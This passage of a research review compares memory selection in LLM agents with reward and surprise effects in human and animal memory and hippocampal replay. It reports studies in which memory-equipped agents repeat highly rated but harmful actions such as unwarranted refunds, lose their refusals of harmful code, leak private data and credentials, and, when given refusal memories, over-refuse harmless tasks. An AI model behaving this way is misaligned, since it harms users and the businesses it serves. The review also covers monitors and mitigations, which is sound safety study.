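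Utility scores may be useful in practice even though they only predict success and don't measure causal benefit. On the coding benchmark, agents solved 42.9% of new tasks when they ranked memories by similarity alone, 45.7% when they ranked by utility alone, and 51.4% when they combined the two. The combination also did better than either one alone on the function-use benchmark. Utility scores probably help because many memories with low scores really are bad.

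### Retrieving memories that match an emotion

Some agents retrieve memories partly by emotional tone. *Emotional RAG* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for chatbots that play fictional or historical characters. GPT-3.5 rates each question and each memory from 1 to 10 on eight emotions: joy, acceptance, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. The system ranks memories by how closely they match the question in both emotion and meaning, then puts the top ten in the prompt.

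Huang and colleagues tried four ways of combining the two measures: adding them, multiplying them, and selecting by one and then re-ranking by the other, in either order. The best method depended on the test.

They evaluated the characters with personality questionnaires and compared the results with labels from a website where people vote on characters' personalities. One test used the Big Five traits, and another used the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs system. In the main dataset of 32 characters, the number whose whole profile matched was:

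| Model | Big Five, ordinary retrieval | Big Five, emotional retrieval | 16 types, ordinary retrieval | 16 types, emotional retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen-72B | 3 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 14 |

Emotional retrieval clearly helped Qwen-72B, but the results for the other two models were mixed. On two smaller sets of characters, the number of complete matches rose by one or two in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. These numbers are too small to show a reliable benefit.

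The system built by Huang and colleagues imitates mood-congruent recall, because it retrieves memories whose tone matches that of the question. Huang and colleagues instead present their results as support for the theory of mood-dependent memory, in which people remember an event better when they are in the same mood as when they learned it. But the system has no lasting mood, since the emotion comes from each new question, and a chatbot's questionnaire answers are not evidence about human memory.

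The personality tests also can't show whether emotional retrieval distorts what the agent believes. For example, a character might have 80 pleasant memories of a café and 20 unpleasant ones. The ten memories that best match the emotion of a question could all be unpleasant if someone asks sadly whether the café is any good, and all pleasant if they ask cheerfully. The covariance between a memory's weight and its outcome would then change sign with the tone of the question, and so would the error in the character's answer. Researchers could test for this by asking a character the same factual question in several tones and comparing its answers with everything in its memory bank.

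## Feedback loops when agents learn from remembered successes

A retrieved memory affects the current task, and the record of that task can become a new memory. Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund and the customer gives it a high rating. The agent stores the exchange as a success. When a similar complaint arrives, it retrieves the exchange, issues another refund and gets another high rating. It now has two memories in favour of refunds, although nobody has checked whether either refund was justified.

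### How a preference compounds

Suppose the agent at first refunds 10% of complaints and fixes the problem in the other 90%. Customers give high ratings to 90% of refunds and 60% of fixes. The agent stores only highly rated exchanges, and in the next round it uses each response as often as it appears among the exchanges it has just stored. The odds of a refund then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in every round:

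$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \frac{1}{9} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

Refunds rise from 10% of responses to 56% after six rounds and 86% after ten, because each round starts from behaviour that the previous round has already skewed. If the agent's behaviour stayed fixed, a replay rule with the same bias would multiply the odds of a refund by 1.5 only once.

The selection causes this drift. If the agent stored every exchange, refunds would stay at 10% on average. But selection also improves such an agent when the ratings match what the designer wants. If customers instead gave high ratings to 60% of refunds and 90% of fixes, refunds would fall to about 1% after six rounds.

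An agent that overrates an action will normally keep taking it, see it fail, and lower its estimate. A memory bank that stores only successes prevents this correction because it never records the failures.

### Agents repeat what similar memories show

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied the loop in three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each began with 100 to 180 records of past tasks and retrieved one to four of them for each new task.

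The more similar the retrieved tasks were to the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the outputs stored with those tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On its own, this correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

In a second, more direct test, Xiong and colleagues kept the driving agent's retrieved tasks the same but replaced its stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved at once, so errors in the retrieved records had been causing errors in new plans. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time, as it would if each copied mistake became another example to copy.

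They then compared four rules for admitting new records. The strictest, meant to represent a human reviewer, admitted an attempt only if it matched the known correct answer closely enough.

| Admission rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
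| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Strict admission was best for all three agents, and for health records it used fewer than half as many memories as storing everything. The driving agent kept improving with strict admission, and after about 2,000 tasks it overtook the version that retrieved only correct paths.

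This is strong evidence that selecting by outcome can help, at least when successes are repeatable. But the best rule needed the correct answers, which a working agent rarely has. When a language model was the judge instead, the driving agent did worse than if it had stored nothing.

### Deleting memories that did not help

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records according to how useful they later proved. Each time the agent retrieved a record, the evaluator scored the new attempt. Once a record had enough of these scores, the system deleted it if their average was too low. This average is a kind of utility score, so it can be low for a good record if the tasks it was retrieved for were hard.

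With the strict evaluator, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Driving performance improved by less than a point. The deleted records tended to have tasks that looked similar to the current one but outputs that differed from what the agent went on to produce, so they were poor examples.

With the language-model judge, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% and driving success from 37.0% to 34.0%. Results on health records improved slightly. A poor judge can admit bad records to memory and later delete good ones.

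Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved was safer. It usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and made the memory much smaller. Combining the two deletion rules under strict evaluation cut the health-record memory from 1,012 records to 248 and raised accuracy to 42.9%.

### Repeating actions that earned good ratings

In these tests, a high score nearly always meant a good answer, at least under the strict evaluator. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it doesn't. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback they received, then a new request for which the best-rated action was wrong.

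In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated previously successful actions against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without memories of past successes, none of the seven models tested ever did this.

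The contrast with the no-memory runs is good evidence that the histories caused the behaviour. But Shao and colleagues wrote the histories by hand, so the cases test only the later part of the loop, in which an agent retrieves a memory and imitates it. They don't show how often an agent would build up such a history by itself.

Shao and colleagues also simulated the whole loop in customer service, with an agent that handled 100 rounds of requests and learned from the ratings. They tested it on the same ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly became much more common. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. This was a single scenario with ten test queries, so it shows that the loop can happen but not how likely it is. The sudden change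 is plausible, though, because an agent that reads only a few top-ranked memories can behave differently as soon as one new memory ranks among them.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested biased ratings on a larger scale in *MemEvoBench*. They gave nine models memory banks that mixed correct and misleading entries, then asked three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy. The system added each answer to memory. In one version it also added feedback from a simulated user, who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice.

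Three of the models also answered the questions without memory. These were their rates of unsafe answers in the third round:

| Condition | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 66.7% | 64.8% | 21.2% |
| Misleading memory | 89.8% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| Misleading memory and biased feedback | 94.4% | 84.4% | 80.0% |

Across all nine models, the unsafe rate averaged 76% in the first round, with or without feedback. By the third round, it was 75% without feedback and 86% with it. Biased feedback therefore added to the effect of the misleading memories. The agents could read which answers had pleased the user, and they gave more answers of that kind. The system kept every answer, so the bias did not come from selective storage.

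A second set of tasks, in which agents did office work with software tools, is harder to interpret. Without feedback, unsafe actions rose from 76% in the first round to 84% in the third. But Xie and colleagues also ran two of the models without memory and saw a similar rise, so the later tasks were probably harder. Feedback still made a difference, as the third-round rate with it was 90%.

### Harm from any accumulated memory

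Other effects don't depend on a biased rating. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. Before it had these strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, produced working harmful code for 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

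In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why notes about fixing software would make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. They used two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory saves reusable procedures from successful attempts. The other, from *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), writes short lessons from both successes and failures. The agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, and the researchers then tested them on harmful requests.

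Longer prompts can make a model less careful whatever they contain. As a control, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. Averaged over the five models that they tested in every condition, the agents carried out harmful requests at these rates:

| Setting | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | Longer instructions, no memory |
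|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 41.2% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household tasks | 23.3% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

The content of the memories therefore caused the increase. Selecting for success doesn't seem to be the main reason, since a system that also learned from failures did about as much damage as one that kept only successes, though the two systems also differ in other ways. A simpler explanation is that refusing is almost never the right response to a harmless task, so even a complete and accurate record of such tasks would contain many examples of how to get things done and hardly any of when to stop.

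Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either a general procedure or a step that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in a few, such as lighting something in a house. But in 39% of the household cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so some of the earlier responses were safe only because the agent had failed to complete the task.

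The unsafe rate rose early and didn't come back down, even in runs of more than 800 steps. It was also higher when the agent retrieved more memories at a time.

### Separating memory from changes in the tasks

An agent that becomes less safe over several months may simply be getting riskier requests. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,867 emails from a mailbox at the energy company Enron, covering the period before its collapse. As the emails became more sensitive, violations such as leaks of private information accumulated both for an agent with memory and for one without.

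To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers froze the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave it the same 40 requests each time, without storing the answers. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from something it had retrieved. An example of a violation might be an assistant at a medical practice answering one patient's question with details from another patient's records.

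In tests of eight memory designs, most became less safe as memory grew. In a simulated medical practice and university office, the designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30–50%, while a short-term memory that kept only recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of past interactions made some designs safer, but violation rates still rose as memory grew, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

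Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had caused violations in a pilot run, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. These results didn't depend on rewards, since the agents accumulated routine correspondence whether or not it had gone well.

The researchers found a similar trend in agents that work directly with a user's files and software. They gave the agents 20 routine development jobs and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes to their memory. As these notes grew, the agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. No agent pointed out the problem. The risk also depended on the platform, as GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on one and 30% on the other.

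### Storing failures too

An obvious remedy for a memory full of successes is to store failures as well. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on shopping-website tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 39.0% of the tasks without memory.

| Memory system | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse (complete attempts) | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (procedures) | 44.4% | 42.2% |
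| ReasoningBank (lessons) | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Including failed attempts in memory helped ReasoningBank most, probably because it has separate instructions for extracting lessons from them. Agent Workflow Memory has no such instructions, so it could store a failed attempt as a procedure to follow. In all three systems, storing only successes was still better than having no memory.

Lessons from failures may be more useful than lessons from successes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that agents in two simulated environments did better with lessons from failed runs alone than from successful runs alone, and best with both. But when a system stored only the lessons, without links to the evidence behind them, using failed runs alone also produced the most regressions, or cases where memory made results worse. The regression rate was 9.3% in one environment and 9.4% in the other.

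One reason may be that a failure doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, isolated this problem with 256 invented jobs that an agent could do with either of two tools. For each job, the better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A model saw one previous run, whose outcome the experiment had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

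The 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs when they read a lesson drawn from a chance failure of the better tool, and in 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. One failure was never enough to make the worse tool the better choice. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. This makes sense, because without that statement a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken.

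Lessons from lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect. This may seem surprising given the danger of remembering successes, but the models could check the lesson against a record of at least 180 runs of each tool, which an agent that remembered only successes would not have. Six of the 11 current models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect of chance failures, while any effect was small in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

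Nakayashiki also changed the instructions for writing lessons. Adding a short note to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after success and failure, and allowing the model to conclude that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1%.

Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and kept the memories of refusing them. This largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had become too ready to refuse. The right mix of memories depends on the requests the agent will face, which its designer may not know in advance.

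### Treating memories as references

Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were for reference only and that they had to decide independently. This simple change was useful but left most of the problem in place. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 handwritten cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

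Xie and colleagues compared a warning of this kind with a tool that let agents correct misleading memories before answering. On the question tasks with biased feedback, the average rate of unsafe answers in the third round was 86% with neither, 70% with the warning and 50% with the tool. Agents with the tool could also search the web, which may account for some of the improvement. In the office-style tasks, agents with the tool could correct memories but not search, and the rate fell only from 90% to 82%.

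A more radical option is to stop storing lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it, because the agent still has records of the attempts it made while following that lesson and can draw the same wrong conclusion from them again. Their system keeps records of what happened, writes guidance for each new task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards.

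They tested it with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of learning, the average success rates on new tasks were:

| What the agent kept | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

They also compared discarding the guidance with saving it for later tasks, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Discarding was better in all four comparisons. The difference was largest for Llama 4 Scout, which solved 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it, about the same as with no memory at all. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference on the same tasks was only 3.3 points.

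This is good evidence that stored lessons can do harm that the underlying records do not. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found that bad lessons were associated with later bad lessons but did not show that the earlier ones caused the later ones. Keeping only the records doesn't completely eliminate the feedback loop, since an agent can still imitate a mistake it finds in one of them.

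### Checking outcomes better

The results of Xiong and colleagues suggest that an accurate evaluator is essential, but those of Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a mediocre one is good enough. ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and on the shopping tasks it was right only 72.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were between 70% and 90% accurate, the agent's success rate hardly changed, though it was highest with a perfect judge.

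The difference may be partly due to how each system handles a judge's wrong verdict. In the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, a failed attempt that the judge wrongly accepts becomes an example to copy. ReasoningBank only extracts a lesson from the attempt, and that lesson may still be sensible.

The kind of error matters too. The simulated judges made mistakes at random, which weakens selection without favouring any particular action. In the refund example, reversing 20% of the ratings at random would lower the growth factor from 1.5 to about 1.3. A judge that makes the same mistake every time, like a customer who always prefers a refund, is more dangerous, but the test of ReasoningBank doesn't cover that case.

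An independent reviewer might catch consistent mistakes. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one to systems in which models train on tasks they set themselves. This training changes a model's weights instead of its memory, but one test measured how well the trained models resisted misleading memories like those in the cases from Shao and colleagues. One model resisted 61% of the time before training itself and 34% afterwards. When a separate language model reviewed the training and gave feedback, it resisted 73% of the time. Five of the six models tested resisted more often with a reviewer than without one, and the sixth showed no change.

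Better scoring can't prevent harm from memories that the system scored correctly. The harmless tasks in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues really had gone well, and much of the office correspondence had no score at all. The system has to check such memories when the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved material, and predicts a violation before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% in the university office. However, roughly half of its warnings in the medical practice were false alarms, and a larger share were false in the university office. The agent could respond to a warning by answering without memory, and a false alarm would then only deprive it of the help that the memory would have given.

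## Reward, surprise and extremes in human and animal memory

The designer of an artificial agent decides which experiences it will favour. In people and animals, researchers have to infer this preference from behaviour and brain activity, and they often find that it depends on something other than reward.

### Separating reward from surprise

Large rewards are often surprising, so if people remember well-rewarded events better, either the size of the reward or the surprise could be the cause. In *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory*, Rouhani and Niv (2021) separated the two by asking people what they expected. On each trial, a picture indicated which category of reward was on offer. The participant estimated what that category paid on average, then saw the actual payout together with a second picture. Each picture appeared on only one trial,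 so the researchers could relate memory for it to a single payout and a single expectation.

The reward prediction error is the payout minus the estimate, a simple version of the TD error. Its signed value is high only for good surprises, but its absolute value is high for bad ones too. A later test scored memory for each picture from 1 (a confident miss) to 8 (a confident hit).

People remembered the payout pictures better when the payout had surprised them more. Neither the direction of the surprise nor the size of the reward made a detectable difference. Rouhani and Niv had found the same effect of surprise, regardless of direction, in 2018 in work with Kenneth Norman. This time it also appeared in a group that had no reason to memorise the pictures, so it wasn't a deliberate strategy. The effect was modest. In one experiment, the average score for payout pictures was 5.79 when payouts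 varied widely and 5.54 when they varied little.

People's memory for the first picture of each trial followed a different pattern. A second experiment used two categories, such as indoor scenes that paid about 20 cents and outdoor scenes that paid about 80. Scenes from the better category signaled a higher reward, and people remembered them better. So the same people showed a salience-weighted preference when the reward arrived and something closer to a reward-weighted preference when they were anticipating it.

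Whether a payout was higher or lower than people expected affected their preferences but not their memory. When Rouhani and Niv offered a choice between the two pictures from one trial, people tended to choose the payout picture if the payout had been higher than they estimated.

Other studies, including the gambling study by Qasim and colleagues, do find that good surprises improve memory more than bad ones. In *Trial-by-Trial Modulation of Associative Memory Formation by Reward Prediction Error*, a model based on signed errors explained people's memory for associations better than two models based on unsigned errors. One proposed explanation is that in many of these tasks people pick an option first, so a good outcome also confirms their choice, whereas participants in Rouhani and Niv's task only made estimates during learning. Age may matter too, since Rouhani and Niv cite a study in which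 adolescents showed the signed effect and adults did not.

### Remembering the best and worst outcomes

In *Remembering the best and worst of times*, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013) tested whether this kind of selective memory affects decisions. People repeatedly chose between doors and learned each door's outcomes only by trying it. One door always gave 20 points and another gave 40 or nothing with equal probability. In a matching pair, one door always took away 20 points and the other took away 40 or nothing. After six blocks of 48 choices, participants reported the first outcome that came to mind for each door and estimated how often each outcome had occurred.

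Participants tended to think of the extreme outcomes first, and judged them more frequent than the middle outcome of zero. Rarity can't explain this, because the outcomes were equally common. Madan and colleagues propose an extreme-outcome rule, under which people overweight the largest gains and losses.

The rule predicts a particular pattern of risk-taking. If a person recalls each extreme twice as often as the zero, the risky gain seems worth 26.7 points instead of 20, and the risky loss seems to cost 26.7. That person should gamble more for gains than for losses. A second experiment added 40 points to every outcome, so that nobody lost anything but zero became the worst result. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, give the choice rates for both experiments:

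| Experiment | Gambled on the better pair of doors | Gambled on the worse pair of doors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (from −40 to +40) | 45% | 35% |
| 2 (from 0 to 80) | 55% | 14% |

People gambled more on the better pair both times. In the first experiment they still chose the risky gain less than half the time, so the evidence for the rule is the difference between the columns. The bias in choice also grew with the bias in memory. This correlation fits the idea that memory drives the choices, but both biases could have a common cause, such as paying more attention to extremes.

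When people read about the odds instead of experiencing them, they usually do the opposite, taking more risks for losses than for gains. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* found this reversal within the same participants, again with even odds. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, by Guo, Simonsen and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment with 277 people, who still overweighted the extremes when they made their final choices up to seven days after learning.

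An outcome is extreme only relative to the others in the same setting. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* gives the example of a choice between a sure 20 points and an even chance of 10 or 30. People gamble less often when the other options are worth more, so that 10 is the worst outcome, than when they are worth less, so that 30 is the best. Holwerda and Newell, in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, contrast theories in which only the best and worst outcomes have special influence with theories in which influence grows steadily with distance from the middle. Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2018), in *Living near the edge*, found that outcomes close to the extremes also influence choices, which is hard for the first kind of theory to explain.

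*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* varied rarity and extremity separately. People acted as though rare outcomes happened less often than they did, and this effect was considerably larger than the tendency to overweight extreme outcomes. When a rare outcome was also extreme, the two effects partly cancelled, so people do not always overrate long shots. People likely underweight rare outcomes partly because they rely on small samples, which often contain no rare events. Someone who makes ten tries at the bet that pays 100 with probability 0.01 has about a 90% chance of never winning.

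### Why favouring extremes can be sensible

Lieder and colleagues argue that this bias may be a good use of limited time. Suppose a person judges an option by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. Under their theory, utility-weighted sampling, the probability that outcome o comes to mind is

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar u|$$

where p(o) is the outcome's true probability, u(o) is its utility (how good or bad it is for the person) and ū is a reference point, the average utility of outcomes in similar situations. The person then partly corrects for the skew by giving each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|u(o) − ū| and taking the weighted average.

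One example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, where surviving has a probability of 5/6 and is worth 1, while dying is worth minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would need to imagine 51 to be 99.99% sure of considering death at least once. With utility-weighted sampling, one is enough. The resulting estimate of the game's value is about minus a billion, six times worse than the true average, but it still leads to the correct decision not to play.

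With only one sample, reweighting can't remove this error, because a weighted average of one item is that item, whatever its weight. The bias shrinks as samples are added. If the bet's reference point is its true mean of 1, a win is 99 away from it and a loss is 1 away, but losses are 99 times as common, so each comes to mind half the time. The average estimate then falls from 50 with one sample to about 1.4 with ten.

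The utility-weighted strategy may not be optimal when samples are few. Lieder and colleagues derive the formula by minimising the variance of the estimate and neglecting its bias, because they show that the bias shrinks faster than the variance as samples accumulate. That argument is weakest for very small samples, which are the ones the theory is meant to explain. On the bet, a person with ten utility-weighted samples would correctly prefer the safe option worth 2 about 83% of the time. With ten ordinary samples the figure is 90%, because the person usually misses the win, and ignoring the win happens to lead to the right choice here. With 40 samples, the utility-weighted strategy is right 98% of the time and ordinary sampling only 67%.

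A similarly titled paper, *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018), proposes a formula that takes the number of samples into account:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o)-\bar u|\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{|u(o)-\bar u|\sqrt{s}}}$$

Here s is the number of samples and ū is the option's true average utility. With many samples, this rule matches the original. With one sample, it favours a win on the bet over a loss by about 70 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, so it favours extremes slightly less when there are few samples to correct for them.

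Lieder and colleagues also tested the theory on judgements of frequency. They asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and analysed the answers of the 78 who passed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of murder roughly 160-fold but were about right on headaches. The experiments with even odds can separate the effects of extremity and rarity, but this survey alone can't, because the extreme events were also the rare ones.

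The theory fits a good deal of data on choices, but the number of imagined outcomes was adjusted to fit each set of experiments. The best-fitting number was four for the memory experiments, two for a related set of choice experiments and ten for gambles that people read about. For those gambles, the theory predicted choices much better than a standard version of prospect theory, the leading account of risky choice, but not as well as the best models built specifically to match such data.

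### The difference from replay by TD error

Lieder and colleagues suggest that the brain could learn utility-weighted sampling if each outcome strengthened its memory in proportion to the size of the prediction error. This makes the method look almost identical to prioritized replay with α = 1 and full importance-sampling weights, apart from two important differences.

One difference is what each outcome is compared with. A TD learner compares it with the agent's estimate for that action. For the door that gives 40 points or nothing, the correct estimate is 20. Both outcomes differ from it by 20, so the agent replays them equally often. Replay by TD error would therefore produce no bias in the Madan experiments. People do show a bias, and utility-weighted sampling explains it by comparing each outcome with the average across all the doors. In the first experiment that average was near zero,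 so only the 40 stood out. The theory predicts that the bias would vanish if people saw only the two doors that gave points, since the average would then be 20.

The other difference is the number of samples. An agent that replays millions of transitions can let its corrections average out over many small updates, but a person who thinks of two or three outcomes and then decides cannot, so a bias remains even though the weights are correct.

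### Gain and need in the hippocampus

The experiments so far measured what people could recall or recognise, but replay in the brain is a closer counterpart of a replay buffer. The hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular location. During rest and sleep, these cells fire in rapid sequences that trace paths. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) describes some sequences that run forward, some that run backward from where the animal has stopped, and some that trace routes through a different environment.

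Mattar and Daw proposed their gain-times-need measure in 2018 to explain which of these sequences the brain selects. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, write the gain from replaying an experience in state s as

$$\text{gain} = \sum_a Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)\,\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

where Q_new contains the value estimates after the replay, and π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing each action before and after it. Need is the number of times the animal expects to be in that state, with later visits discounted. The two multiply because the improvement pays off once per visit.

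Suppose the left arm of a junction is worth 4 to a rat and the right arm is worth 1, but the rat overrates the right arm and takes it 70% of the time. Replaying the right arm corrects the estimate, and the rat now goes left 90% of the time, up from 30%. The gain per visit is 0.6 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If the rat expects to pass the junction twice more, the replay is worth 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. Replaying a huge reward that the rat already seeks every time would bring no gain, because its behaviour would stay the same.

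Gain and need account for the direction of many replay sequences. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* explains that an unexpected outcome raises the gain of the states behind the animal, which favours reverse replay after a run. Need is highest for the states just ahead, which favours forward replay before a run.

It is less clear whether a brain could calculate gain. It would have to try out an update for every stored experience, record how much each one helped, and undo all but the best. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, consider this unlikely and offer a simpler rule. A memory's priority is its strength, which depends on reward and on how often the experience occurred, multiplied by its similarity to the memory just replayed. The rule also temporarily blocks repeats. In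 three simulated navigation tasks, it did almost as well as Mattar and Daw's. Replay that looks well chosen is therefore only weak evidence that the brain computes gain and need.

### Replay of small rewards, shocks and neglected paths

Reward influences replay. For example, larger rewards tend to be followed by more reverse replay. But several experiments have found that replay favours something other than reward.

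Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, trained five rats to collect a small drink of chocolate milk at a checkpoint and one ten times larger at a goal. They then moved the small drink to a new checkpoint. While the rats were learning the new route, their hippocampal activity represented the paths to the new small reward more often than the path from there to the familiar large one. This fits the idea of gain, since the rats had nothing left to learn about the large reward. Late in learning, the path represented most often was an efficient shortcut that the rats had seldom taken.

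Replay can also favour bad outcomes. In rats, paths to an unpleasant outcome are especially prominent in replay while the animal is avoiding them. Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, looked for a similar effect in 28 people navigating between images to avoid electric shocks. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity, to infer which images a person's brain was representing. Reverse replay was stronger after an outcome that meant a shock than after a safe one. Despite this, the participants as a group learned no faster from shocks than from safe outcomes.

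A third pattern resembles the rules that aim for coverage. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After feedback, they replayed the paths they had recently visited less often, perhaps to keep those memories from fading.

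### Why a forgetful agent replays its bad choices

Antonov and colleagues tried to explain a stranger result from a 2020 experiment by Eldar and colleagues. People moved among eight images, each worth a known number of points, and had to learn which image lay in which direction. Those who planned flexibly tended to replay their poor moves after making them. This seemed to help, because they were then less likely to repeat those moves.

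In the model that Antonov and colleagues built, the agent acts only on stored value estimates, and uses a world model during rest to correct them. It forgets in two ways. After each trial, every value estimate drifts toward the average reward the agent has been receiving:

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\phi)\,Q + \phi\,\bar r$$

Here φ is the rate of forgetting. The world model drifts too, toward treating every possible destination as equally likely.

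The first kind of forgetting makes the agent optimistic about bad actions. Say a good move is worth 10, a bad one is worth 2, and the agent has been averaging 9. With φ = 0.2, four rounds of forgetting without any new experience raise its estimate for the bad move to 6.1 and lower its estimate for the good one only to 9.4. The agent also keeps choosing the good move, so it keeps relearning that move's value.

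The second kind makes the world model pessimistic, because the average over all destinations is lower than what a competent agent earns. If that average is 5 and the model is half forgotten, it predicts 7.5 for the good move and 3.5 for the bad one. Replaying the good move would lower an accurate estimate of 9.4, while replaying the bad move would correctly lower the estimate of 6.1 toward 3.5. Even a completely forgotten model, which predicts 5 for everything, would improve the estimate for the bad move.

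So the agent does best to replay mostly its mistakes, which makes its estimates of those moves more accurate without making it more pessimistic overall. When Antonov and colleagues fitted the model to each person's choices, it predicted a measurable amount of replay for 20 participants. In simulations with those participants' settings, the agent replayed poor moves more often than good ones, which matches what Eldar and colleagues had found in recordings of brain activity. By the model's estimate, replay made these participants about 5% more likely to choose the best move. But it also estimated that replay harmed two of them on average, because their world models were so degraded that they mistook some bad moves for good ones. An agent can't tell whether replay is helping or harming it, because it calculates the gain with the same faulty world model.

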